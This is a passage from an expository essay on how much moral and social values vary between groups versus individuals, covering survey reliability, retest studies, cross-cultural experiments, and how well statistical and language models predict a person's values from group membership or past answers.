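Other studies have found large differences between neighbouring groups. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports on 290 people in 18 camps who decided how much rice to keep or share. Everyone in the least generous camp kept all of it, while people in the most generous camp kept 27% on average. Differences between camps accounted for 42.9% of the variance, several times the share that differences between countries explain for most survey questions. People shared more in camps with stable membership, where they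 could expect to keep the same neighbours.

Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill's *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City* (2011) describes an experiment in which residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne, England, divided money with someone who could not refuse the split. On average, people in the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half, and people in the deprived one about a tenth. If gifts within each neighbourhood had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between the neighbourhoods would account for 39% of the variance. But the researchers chose neighbourhoods at opposite extremes of deprivation, so a typical pair would differ less.

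Residents of the same city share laws, schools and national media but can still have very different reasons to trust a stranger with money. Even if much of the variation in how people play a game is between groups, that is therefore weak evidence of a deep cultural difference.

### Accidents and excuses

American and European courts usually treat a deliberate killing as worse than an accidental one, and many psychologists have assumed that people everywhere judge wrongs this way. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

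People judged stories about a man who hits someone, steals a bag, poisons a well or breaks a food taboo. In half of the versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, and in the rest he acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Overall, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale by five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Intent also mattered more for some wrongs than for others, multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for breaking a food taboo.

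In a second set of stories, a man hits someone for a different reason each time. Every society was more lenient if he acted in self-defence or had to get past someone to put out a fire. No society excused him for believing that hitting weak people is good for them. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but made no difference on Yasawa.

Barrett and colleagues used statistical models to divide the variation in judgements into several parts. The units have no everyday meaning, but parts in the same column can be compared with each other.

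| Source of variation | Four kinds of wrong | Reasons for hitting someone |
|---|---|---|
| Which wrong or reason the story described | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| Overall harshness of a society | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| Overall harshness of a person within a society | 0.81 | 1.60 |
| A society's reaction to a particular wrong or reason | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Some people judge everything more harshly than others do. For the four wrongs, about 57% of this variation in overall harshness was between societies (1.05 out of 1.86). When the same people judged reasons for hitting someone, the figure was only 19%. Both figures are imprecise because there were just ten societies, but they suggest that the share between societies depends heavily on the question. In the second column, the reason for the blow matters most, because people everywhere distinguished between fighting off an attacker and hitting someone without an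 excuse.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, published by Cognition and Culture, he noted that Yasawans gave nearly the same mild answer to every story in the first set, and suggested that they may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper response. In addition, the theft took place between strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other. Clark Barrett conceded in reply that differences in how people understood the stories could explain some or even all of the variation.

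Sperber's suggestion can't explain everything the Yasawans did, because they used the same scale to excuse self-defence. In another study, Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than North Americans did, but they also responded more to a prompt to think about a character's thoughts. This fits the idea that they can consider intentions but are less inclined to do so unprompted.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that the importance of intent varies mainly between situations within each society. American law, for example, holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for any injury it causes, however careful the owner was. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings disaster on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. But Malagasy people clearly understood the importance of intent when Astuti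 and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, asked them about other wrongs. If someone killed a neighbour's chicken by accident, an apology and compensation would settle the matter, but killing it deliberately would lead to a village assembly and a punishment.

These examples show that it would be a mistake to divide societies into those that care about intent and those that don't. The claim that most of the variation lies between situations has weaker support. In the 2016 data, the effect of intent varied about as much between societies (0.26) as between kinds of wrong (0.25). Barrett and Saxe also cite a larger figure from the table, 0.64, but that figure measures how harshly each society judges each wrong, not how much intent matters.

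### Norms among Kenyan herders

Social norms may also cause differences between groups. In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew studied four ethnic groups of herders in northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how to behave, covering cooperation, crime and punishment, cattle raiding, family life and customs that mark group membership.

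They then calculated the cultural FST, the share of variation that lies between groups, for pairs of groups. It ranged from 0.2% to 5.8% between clans of the same ethnic group or between Turkana from different territories, and from 8.7% to 21.5% between ethnic groups. Even the lowest figure between ethnic groups is about seven times the 1.2% average that Desmet and colleagues found for ethnic groups within countries.

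The choice of questions and places may help explain the high figures. Handley and Mathew asked about rules for a herding life, while Desmet and colleagues used surveys covering many general opinions. The Kenyan samples also came from a few clans in particular places, so some differences between places may have counted as differences between ethnic groups. Comparing two groups at a time does not explain the high figures, since it tends to give lower shares than comparing all the groups together. If every pair of the four Kenyan groups had a share of 15%, all four together would have a share of about 21%.

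Another likely reason is that these communities enforce norms of their own. Turkana men who show cowardice during a cattle raid face beatings and fines from men of their own age group. Turkana norms forbid stealing cattle from any of the nearly one million other Turkana but encourage raids on other ethnic groups. In one Turkana area, these raids cause half of all deaths among adult men.

Handley and Mathew also described strangers in need and asked whether it was right to help them. When the cultural FST between two groups was 15% instead of 5%, the predicted chance of approving of cooperation was nearly halved. Groups further apart in their norms also tended to live further apart (correlation 0.93), which makes the two influences hard to separate. But norms about raiding were less closely tied to distance, and they predicted cooperation best. The Rendille were an exception because they were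 more willing to help the Samburu, a stronger neighbour whose friendship they needed, than to help Rendille from another clan.

Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, caution that there is no mathematical basis for calling a particular cultural FST "large" or "small". They also show that the effects of a given FST depend on how people interact. Different norms may lead to fighting where groups compete for pasture, but the same differences could go with generosity to outsiders where groups trade or help each other through bad harvests.

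### Rules that many societies share

Despite these differences, some moral rules appear to be nearly universal. In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Nearly all the judgements they found were favourable.

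Observations of daily life also suggest that people everywhere expect each other to help. In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed video recordings of relatives, friends and neighbours in eight cultures on five continents. Someone needed a small favour, such as a knife from across the kitchen, about once every two minutes. People helped seven times as often as they refused, and usually gave a reason when they refused. Speakers of Murrinhpatha, in northern Australia, ignored requests more often than others, but they too usually helped.

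Passing a knife takes almost no effort, so the recordings can't show whether people would agree about larger sacrifices. The ethnographic search shows that societies approve of the seven behaviours, but not which one takes priority when they conflict. Broad rules, like general values, can hide disagreement. Awad and colleagues point out that every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve death.

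Some shared rules set groups against each other. A Turkana man who praises bravery in a raid on the Samburu and a Samburu man who praises bravery in fighting off the raid both express values on Curry's list. They agree that people should be brave and help their own group, but they want opposite outcomes.

A shared tendency can also cause moral judgements to differ from place to place. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people tended to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. If people everywhere defer to their local authorities, their judgements will differ where those authorities disagree.

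### How enforcement could raise the group share

Like the surveys, the experiments and fieldwork show that people in different societies often lean the same way but differ in how strongly they lean. This pattern appears when people rank general values, judge trolley cases or excuse self-defence. The evidence is much less consistent on how much of the variation lies between groups, with estimates ranging from about 1% for ethnic groups in international surveys to 43% for camps in a sharing game.

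Enforcement could explain part of this range. Suppose each country in the 12/48/40 survey began to punish unpopular answers, and this halved people's stable differences from their national average. The variance from those differences would fall from 48 points to 12, and the country share would rise from 12% to 19%, even though no national average had changed.

The Kenyan norms fit this explanation, and so do the high country shares for sexuality and religion in the World Values Survey, since many communities enforce norms about both. But the studies also differ in their questions, samples and group sizes, any of which could produce the same pattern. A fair test would ask the same questions of groups that enforce a norm and groups that only approve of it. It would also need to ask people in private, because punishment may change what they are willing to say without changing what they think.

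## Repeated questioning and checks against behaviour

Most surveys and experiments ask each person a question only once, so some of the variation they find within countries may be noise. Researchers can measure the noise by asking the same people the same questions again. They can also compare people's answers with how those people behave when real money is at stake.

### Reliability

Suppose everyone in the 12/48/40 survey answers again a month later. Each person's two answers contain the same group departure and the same stable personal departure, but different noise. If the noise is equally large both times and unrelated from one occasion to the next, the correlation between the two rounds equals the reliability:

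retest correlation = stable variance / total variance = (12 + 48) / 100 = 0.60

Reliability, like heritability, depends on the sample. If the survey covered only one country, the 12 points of national difference would disappear and the same question would have a reliability of 48/88, or about 0.55.

A retest can overstate a measure's reliability if people remember their first answers and repeat them, and understate it if their values have changed since the first test. A longer gap between tests reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

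A third interview helps to separate noise from real change. With noise alone, the first and third rounds should correlate as strongly as neighbouring rounds do. Real changes accumulate, so they make the correlation fall as the gap grows. If reliability stays constant and each change builds on the last, then:

reliability = (correlation of rounds 1 and 2 × correlation of rounds 2 and 3) / correlation of rounds 1 and 3

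For example, correlations of 0.54, 0.54 and 0.486 give a reliability of 0.60. The underlying attitudes then correlate at 0.90 from one round to the next.

### The dispute over political opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers on political issues were barely consistent from one interview to the next. He concluded that many people had no real opinions and answered almost at random. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that the inconsistency came from the questions, and that people's attitudes looked far more consistent after correcting for measurement error. Ansolabehere's slides in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* list vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents as common sources of such error.

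A low retest correlation fits both views. It will be 0.50 if half the public never changes its answers and the other half answers at random, or if everyone has a real attitude but half the variance in everyone's answers is noise.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. If the questions measure one attitude equally well, and each has reliability r, the average of k questions has a reliability of:

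k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single question with a reliability of 0.40 is a poor guide to a person's attitude, but averaging five such questions raises the reliability to 0.77, and averaging twenty raises it to 0.93. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found a similar steady increase when they averaged more questions. With enough questions, the averages could be nearly as stable as party identification, and they predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

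Their result rules out nearly everyone answering at random, because averaging random answers would not make them more consistent over time, but it is still compatible with half the public having no opinions. Those people's averages would fall near the middle of the scale while everyone else's stayed spread out, so the retest correlation would rise exactly as the formula predicts. Even so, Hatemi and Verhulst write in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* (2015) that Achen's view has the most empirical support.

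Averaging also changes what researchers measure. Someone may be conservative on most moral issues but firmly in favour of legal divorce, and the average hides this exception. A government that wants to know what people think about divorce still has to rely on a few noisy answers.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Moral judgements about particular cases are noisy too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about causing one death to save five people. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

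The two rounds correlated at 0.66 on average, so about a third of the variance was noise if nobody's views really changed. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from approval to disapproval or the reverse. The reversal rate was 8% for a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient to give organs to five others, and 20% for one in which a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal was 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

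These dilemmas are designed to be hard, but answers to other moral questions seem no more stable. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to sacrificial dilemmas, the questions used to measure moral foundations, and a questionnaire about morality as cooperation.

The pattern of reversals bears on the dispute between Converse and Achen. Of the 288 people, 46% never reversed a judgement, 33% reversed one and 21% reversed two or more. If every judgement had the same 14% chance of reversal, the figures would be about 40%, 40% and 20%. Reversals were spread fairly evenly across people, as they would be if everyone's answers contained some noise. A small group of people without opinions would have produced many more repeated reversals. However, the even spread could also have arisen because different people lacked an opinion on different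 dilemmas.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Because some researchers hope to train AI systems on people's moral choices, they have checked whether those choices are stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in factors such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients kept reappearing.

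When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people departed from their own usual choice no more than 1% of the time. For three controversial pairs, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. This measure differs from the 14% reversal rate for the dilemmas. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time has a 24% chance of giving conflicting answers on two randomly chosen occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Since some people were more consistent than others, the actual rate of conflicting answers for the controversial pairs was probably about 20%.

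*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range in a larger study of 404 people. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and were least consistent when the choice involved many trade-offs. Only a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed the three sessions needed for the analysis. If less careful participants tended to drop out, the rate of inconsistency among the general public may be higher.

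Boerstler and colleagues also trained statistical models to predict people's choices for all possible pairs of patients. Models trained on two different sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore more precise. A single session provided so little data that even for a simulated person who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

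Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because in the controversial cases people took longer over choices that departed from their usual one. They were also less consistent when they seemed to give the patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing their moral view. The questionnaire had no option for a tie, so it would have recorded such a person's answers as inconsistent.

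### Errors and changes of mind

Suppose Inês rates divorce at 2 and a month later at 4. If the difference is noise, the average of 3 is the best estimate of her attitude. But if she has thought about it and changed her mind, her attitude is now 4, and averaging would count an opinion she has given up.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their participants a third time to see whether their changes of judgement were considered, reasoning that a change made for good reasons should usually last. Instead, people who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it between the second and third. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it. They made about 19% of the reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample.

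These results suggest that most of the reversals did not come from careful thought. The test is imperfect, though, because people often don't know why their judgements change, and someone who thinks hard about a close dilemma may find good reasons to change sides twice. The ratings were also more consistent between the second and third rounds (0.74) than between the first two (0.66). People may have been settling on a view or starting to remember their earlier answers.

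People sometimes make considered changes to their views when they have to explain them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews about kidney allocation in which four participants changed their minds about what mattered while reasoning aloud. One first said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't count, then began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant.

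In the study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that the models of a person's choices agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Noise alone would not produce that pattern, so some people's way of deciding probably changed. Some began to consider fewer features of the patients, while others fluctuated without a clear direction. Considering fewer features could mean that a person had worked out what matters most or had become tired of the task, and the choices alone can't show which.

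Other changes in judgement depend on how researchers describe a case. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) tested the same people on four types of these framing effects and concluded that the results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgements. A person who changes sides because of the wording has not made a considered change. Retests can't show whether judgements made after deliberation deserve more weight, because that is an ethical question.

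### Change over years

Interviewing the same adults several times over several years can show whether their views change lastingly or fluctuate around a set point. Suppose Duarte rates divorce at 8 and two years later at 5. If his view has changed lastingly, his third answer should be closer to 5 than to 8. If it fluctuates around a set point, his second answer should predict his third no better than his first does.

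In 2020, the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour, which the same Americans had answered three times. Overall, the answers fitted temporary movement around stable set points better than lasting change. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile issues.

Set points can still move over a decade. Hatemi and Verhulst used data on 7,610 Australian adults questioned in 1980, 5,904 of whom took part again about ten years later. After correcting for measurement error, they found that attitudes in the two rounds correlated at 0.82 for social issues such as abortion and divorce, and at 0.84 for religion. Squaring these correlations shows that the earlier attitudes accounted for about 70% of the variance in the later ones. Most of the remaining 30% probably reflects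 real change, though a temporary influence on all of a person's answers would have the same effect on the correlations.

The participants also became slightly more conservative on average. A shift that everyone shares does not change the correlation, so the correlation can be high even when a population's average opinion moves.

Attitudes were much less stable in a younger group, with a correlation of 0.52 between attitudes at about 16 to 19 and those in early adulthood. Some of this gap may arise because the questions differed between the two ages and the second round included only 300 pairs of twins. But the gap also fits other evidence that attitudes become more stable with age.

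### Correcting the country share

Noise makes the country share look too small, because it adds to the variance within countries but almost disappears from national averages over 1,000 people. To correct for this, researchers divide the country share by the fraction of the variance that is not noise:

corrected country share = measured country share / (1 − noise share)

For the 12/48/40 survey, this gives the familiar 20% (0.12 / 0.60).

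Falk and colleagues make the same correction in the appendix to their Global Preference Survey, to check whether noise alone could explain why they found more variation within countries than between them. For willingness to take risks, differences between countries account for 9% of the measured variance. The corrected share would reach half only if noise made up 82% of the measured variance. Earlier research found retest correlations of about 0.6 for the separate parts of this measure, which suggests noise of about 40%. The table applies the same calculation to all six traits.

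| Trait | Measured country share | Country share if noise is 40% | Noise needed for a country share of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 22.5% | 73% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 20.5% | 75% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 20.0% | 76% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 15.0% | 82% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 13.7% | 84% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% | 11.7% | 86% |

The 40% noise level is only an assumption for the other five traits, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion that most variation is within countries.

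The conclusion is less secure for subjects on which countries differ more. In the World Values Survey, the country share for questions about sexuality averaged 31%. Correcting for 20% noise would raise it to 39%, and correcting for 40% noise would raise it to 52%, which would put most of the lasting disagreement between countries. Researchers would need to repeat these questions in many countries to find out which figure is closer.

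The correction removes only the noise in individual answers. If people in some countries habitually choose higher numbers, the correction also makes the false difference this creates between countries look larger. If such habits accounted for 3 of the 12 points between countries in the 12/48/40 survey, the true country share of lasting disagreement would be 16% (9 out of 57), not 20%.

### Checks against real choices

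A question can also get the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Someone who always claims to be generous but never gives anything away will look reliable in a survey. To check for this, researchers compare people's answers with their behaviour.

Falk and colleagues chose their survey questions by testing how well the answers predicted the paid choices of 409 German undergraduates. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The students chose between money today and a larger sum in a year, decided how much to donate to charity, and played games that measured trust, reciprocity and risk taking. They answered the survey questions about each trait a week before or after making the paid choices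 that measured it.

Most of the survey questions predicted the paid choices, but often weakly. Self-ratings, such as how willing people said they were to give to good causes, correlated with the matching choices at between 0.15 (for negative reciprocity) and 0.28 (for altruism and patience), so each explained only 2% to 8% of the variance in those choices. Hypothetical versions of the paid choices predicted them better. The survey worked less well in Kenya than elsewhere for most traits, and poorly for negative reciprocity in most of the countries.

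Noise in both measures could explain some of this weakness, because:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the self-ratings and the paid choices both had a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.28 would mean a true correlation of 0.47, so the two would be far from interchangeable even without noise. Kosfeld and colleagues also found that the paid choices tended to vary together with their hypothetical versions, while the self-ratings formed separate groups. This suggests that choices and self-ratings measure different aspects of a trait.

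Neither paid choices nor self-ratings were better for every purpose. Paid choices matched differences between countries more closely. For example, students in more developed countries made more patient choices but did not rate themselves as more patient. This comparison covered only six countries, so it is weak evidence.

Self-ratings were better at predicting differences between individuals, such as who smoked or invested in securities. But the students reported this behaviour themselves, and people who like to appear generous may exaggerate both their altruism and their good deeds. For instance, self-rated altruism predicted how much students said they did for the environment, but their actual donations to charity did not.

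Paid choices, too, reflect people's circumstances as well as their values. A student who takes the money today may be impatient, or may have rent to pay. If such pressures differ more between countries than within them, paid choices will show large national differences even where people care equally about the future.

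## Predicting a person's values from their groups

Most people never answer a survey, so researchers often have to guess their values from the groups they belong to. Knowing someone's country helps little in predicting their answer to any one question, even though a long list of their answers is usually enough to identify their country.

### From answers to country

Imagine two equally large countries and a question with a country share of 12%, as in the 12/48/40 survey. Each country's average lies about 3.5 points from the midpoint between them. Answers within each country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. If we see one answer and have to guess where it came from, the best we can do is pick the country with the closer average. We will be right 64% of the time:

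accuracy = Φ(3.46 / 9.38) = Φ(0.37) = 0.64

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so one answer is a poor clue.

Suppose we average each person's answers to forty such questions, after reversing some scales so that the same country always has the higher average. The gap between the countries stays the same, but personal differences and noise partly cancel out. If the answers are unrelated within each country, the spread of the averages shrinks by a factor of √40, and the accuracy becomes Φ(0.37 × √40), or 99%.

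Real answers are usually correlated. Someone who accepts divorce is more likely to accept abortion, so the second answer partly repeats the first. The table shows what happens if the correlation between every pair of answers is just 0.1 within each country.

| Number of questions | Accuracy if answers are unrelated | Accuracy if answers correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 76% |
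| 10 | 88% | 80% |
| 40 | 99% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 88% |

Correlations reduce the accuracy here because they run in the same direction as the national differences. They would instead make two countries easier to tell apart if people who accept divorce tended to accept abortion within each country, but one country was more accepting of divorce and the other was more accepting of abortion.

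Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, tried this with real answers from 79,700 people in 60 countries, using up to 189 items from the World Values Survey. For each pair of countries, they trained a separate statistical model on three-quarters of the respondents and used it to predict the country of the rest. The predictions were right 95.5% of the time on average for pairs that included the United States, with a range of 89.8% to 99.3%, and 97.8% of the time on average for pairs that included China.

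Some of this accuracy came from differences in behaviour rather than values. In about half of the American comparisons, the most useful item was whether people had signed a petition, which depends partly on whether anyone asked them to. For China, the most useful items were usually about religion. This helps explain why the models distinguished Chinese respondents from Malaysians more accurately than from Swedes, since Malaysia is very religious and Sweden is not.

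Liew and colleagues also warn that flaws in the data can inflate the accuracy. If interviewers in one country never asked a certain question, the blank answers alone would identify everyone from that country. They left out any item with more than 30% of answers missing in either country, but smaller differences in missing answers could still have raised the models' accuracy.

A stricter test used only ten items about general values, such as the importance of being rich or of caring for the environment. After Liew and colleagues made the usual correction for people's habits in using the scale, the models told Americans and Japanese apart with 73% accuracy, Americans and Chinese with 75%, and Japanese and Chinese with 82%.

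### From country to answers

Guessing a person's values from their group is much harder than guessing their group from their values. In the 12/48/40 survey, knowing someone's country reduces the variance of the error in guessing their answer from 100 to 88, so the typical error only falls from 10 points to 9.4.

Coins behave the same way. Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If we toss one of them 99 times and count the heads, we can tell which coin it is with 98% accuracy, because each toss gives a little evidence and the evidence adds up. But even when we know which coin it is, we can predict the next toss correctly only 60% of the time.

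Each of the forty unrelated answers has a country share of only 12%, but their average has a country share of 85%. Researchers can therefore report very different country shares for the same people, depending on whether they use single questions or a score that combines many. A score designed to separate two countries measures nationality well, but a government deciding whether to allow divorce needs to know what people think about divorce.

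Adding other facts about a person improves predictions only a little. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) used the European Social Survey to predict answers to 42 questions in 30 countries. Within countries, five background characteristics had a typical correlation of 0.21 with people's answers, so they explained about 4% of the variance. Background explained similarly little within countries in the Global Preference Survey.

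According to *DVMap* (2026), a person's religion, income or occupation predicts some kinds of answers in the World Values Survey better than their country does.

Background also explains little about how people judge particular cases. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten sets of ratings, mostly of whether online posts were toxic, polite or ironic. Facts about the raters explained at most 10.6% of the variance in any set. In two sets where people judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable, background explained 9.7% of the variance among mostly American raters but only 0.5% among volunteers from 87 countries.

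The exception was the 2012 American presidential election, where facts about the voters explained 72% of the variance in their choice of candidate. But those facts included political attitudes as well as characteristics such as age and gender, and attitudes can predict a vote very well even if demographic groups predict it poorly.

### What a person's own answers add

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) directly compared background and answers as predictors in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*. They turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into simple statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". For 800 of these people, they tested how well language models (AI systems trained on text) could predict answers withheld from the models.

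The general-purpose models of 2024 did badly. GPT-4o was right 60.3% of the time when given people's backgrounds and 63.5% when given 200 of their answers. Always guessing the world's most common answer would have been right 65.0% of the time. Training on the survey improved accuracy a lot, even for a much smaller model. The table shows results for the easier version of the task, which grouped the possible answers by direction, such as agreement or disagreement.

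| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The world's most common answer | 65.0% |
| Trained model, given the person's background | 67.4% |
| Trained model, given 200 of the person's answers | 73.5% |
| Best trained model, given 200 of the person's answers | 74.7% |

Predicting a person's answers from their background was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than guessing the world's most common answer, and predicting them from the person's other answers was at least 8.5 points more accurate. Jiang and colleagues also made predictions without a language model, by taking a majority vote among the respondents whose answers most resembled the person's. This was right 73.7% of the time. People with similar values were therefore more useful for prediction than people with similar backgrounds.

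Language models still predict people's values poorly from background alone, though the models have improved greatly since 2024. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries and compared them with a lookup table. The table gives the most common answer among people of the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. It predicted 38.8% of answers exactly, while the best model predicted 27.7%. Exact answers are hard to predict on a ten-point scale, but the models also did worse than the table when near misses earned partial credit.

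*General Decision Models* (2026) reports another test, in which the best system predicted 40.4% of 277,500 survey answers from demographic profiles. This test used different questions, so the figure doesn't show whether the system would beat a lookup table.

Better models may predict more accurately than the table, but within-group variance limits how accurate any model can be. If two people have identical profiles and give different answers, no model can get both right from the profile alone.

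Models can also exaggerate how much groups differ. Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the answers models predicted for them. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for real people and 60% to 69% for the models. Chen and colleagues found that the larger models exaggerated at least as much as the small one. Anyone who used such predictions in place of a survey would greatly overestimate how much of the variation lies between groups.

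Wang found a similar problem with two small language models, which predicted some of the differences between countries but almost none of those between people in the same country. Adding the country's name to a person's age, birth year and gender raised the typical correlation between predicted and actual national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Within countries, even much fuller profiles produced predictions that correlated with people's real answers at no more than 0.03. Taking the average of neighbouring countries predicted national averages more accurately than the language models did.

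### Written descriptions of values

Two hundred answers are a lot to ask of a person and hard to interpret. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short description could replace them. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a "value profile", which might mention a high tolerance for offensive language or a strong belief in individual liberty. A second model read the profile and predicted the person's other ratings.

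The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. They predicted ratings of hate speech and toxicity better than demographics did. Demographics predicted American political opinions better, but the demographic data included people's own political leanings. Using profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions.

Sorensen and colleagues then sorted people into groups that each shared a single profile. For political opinions, two groups kept about half of the useful information, and larger numbers of groups roughly reproduced the liberal-conservative divide. For toxicity, two groups kept 60%, but four groups cut across nearly all demographic categories. People can therefore fall into a few distinct camps that don't match any demographic group.

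Later work has improved the profiles. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, had language models interpret people's answers on each subject before combining the results into a profile. When the researchers hid all of a person's answers on one subject, predictions based on these profiles were 5.3% more accurate than predictions based on a list of the person's other answers. The test covered only 480 people and counted some near misses as correct.

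*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found that when language models were given only people's demographics, their predictions clustered around the most typical answers. The predictions became more individual when the models also saw some of each person's survey answers.

### Partial pooling

A person's own answer and their country's average have different weaknesses. The answer contains noise, while the average leaves out everything personal. Partial pooling mixes them, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

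estimate = w × own answer + (1 − w) × country average

The best weight depends on how much of the variation within the country is stable:

w = stable personal variance / (stable personal variance + noise)

In the 12/48/40 survey, w is 48 / (48 + 40), or about 0.55. If the divorce question has the same split, Inês's answer of 2 and Portugal's average of 5 give an estimate for her of 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 5, or about 3.4. Her average over many interviews would be 3, so the estimate is closer to it than either her single answer or the national average is.

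It is more accurate on average, though not for every person. The table gives each method's mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the person's stable value, as a fraction of the total variance in answers.

| Basis for the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| World average | 0.60 |
| Country average | 0.48 |
| One answer from the person | 0.40 |
| Best mixture of the person's answer and the world average | 0.24 |
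| Best mixture of the person's answer and the country average | 0.22 |

The first three errors are the variance that each method misses or adds. The world average misses both the 12 points between countries and the 48 points of stable personal difference, the country average misses the 48, and a single answer adds 40 points of noise. Mixing that answer with the country average gives an error of 48 × 40 / (48 + 40), or about 22 points.

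One noisy answer from a person is therefore a better guide to their values than the exact average of their country. Adding background characteristics wouldn't change this if they predicted values as weakly as they do in the European Social Survey. Explaining another 4% of the variance within countries would only reduce the country average's error from 0.48 to about 0.44.

Once we have the person's answer, knowing their country reduces the error only from 0.24 to 0.22. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o predicted answers only slightly better, if at all, when it was given people's backgrounds in addition to many of their answers. Groups that explain more of the variance would help more. If camps like those found by Sorensen and colleagues accounted for 30 of the 60 points of stable variance, mixing a person's answer with their camp's average would reduce the error to 0.17.

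Partial pooling doesn't require deciding beforehand whether values are mainly national or personal. If people in each country differed only through noise, w would be 0 and everyone's estimate would be their country's average. If answers contained no noise, w would be 1 and the country wouldn't matter. If all countries had the same average, the method would mix each person's answer with the world average. The estimate also depends on how much we know about each person. Someone who has never answered gets the country average. For someone who has answered four times, the noise in their average falls from 40 points to 10, so w rises to 0.83 and the error drops to 0.08.

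All this uses groups only to estimate what individuals value, which is different from letting groups decide separately.

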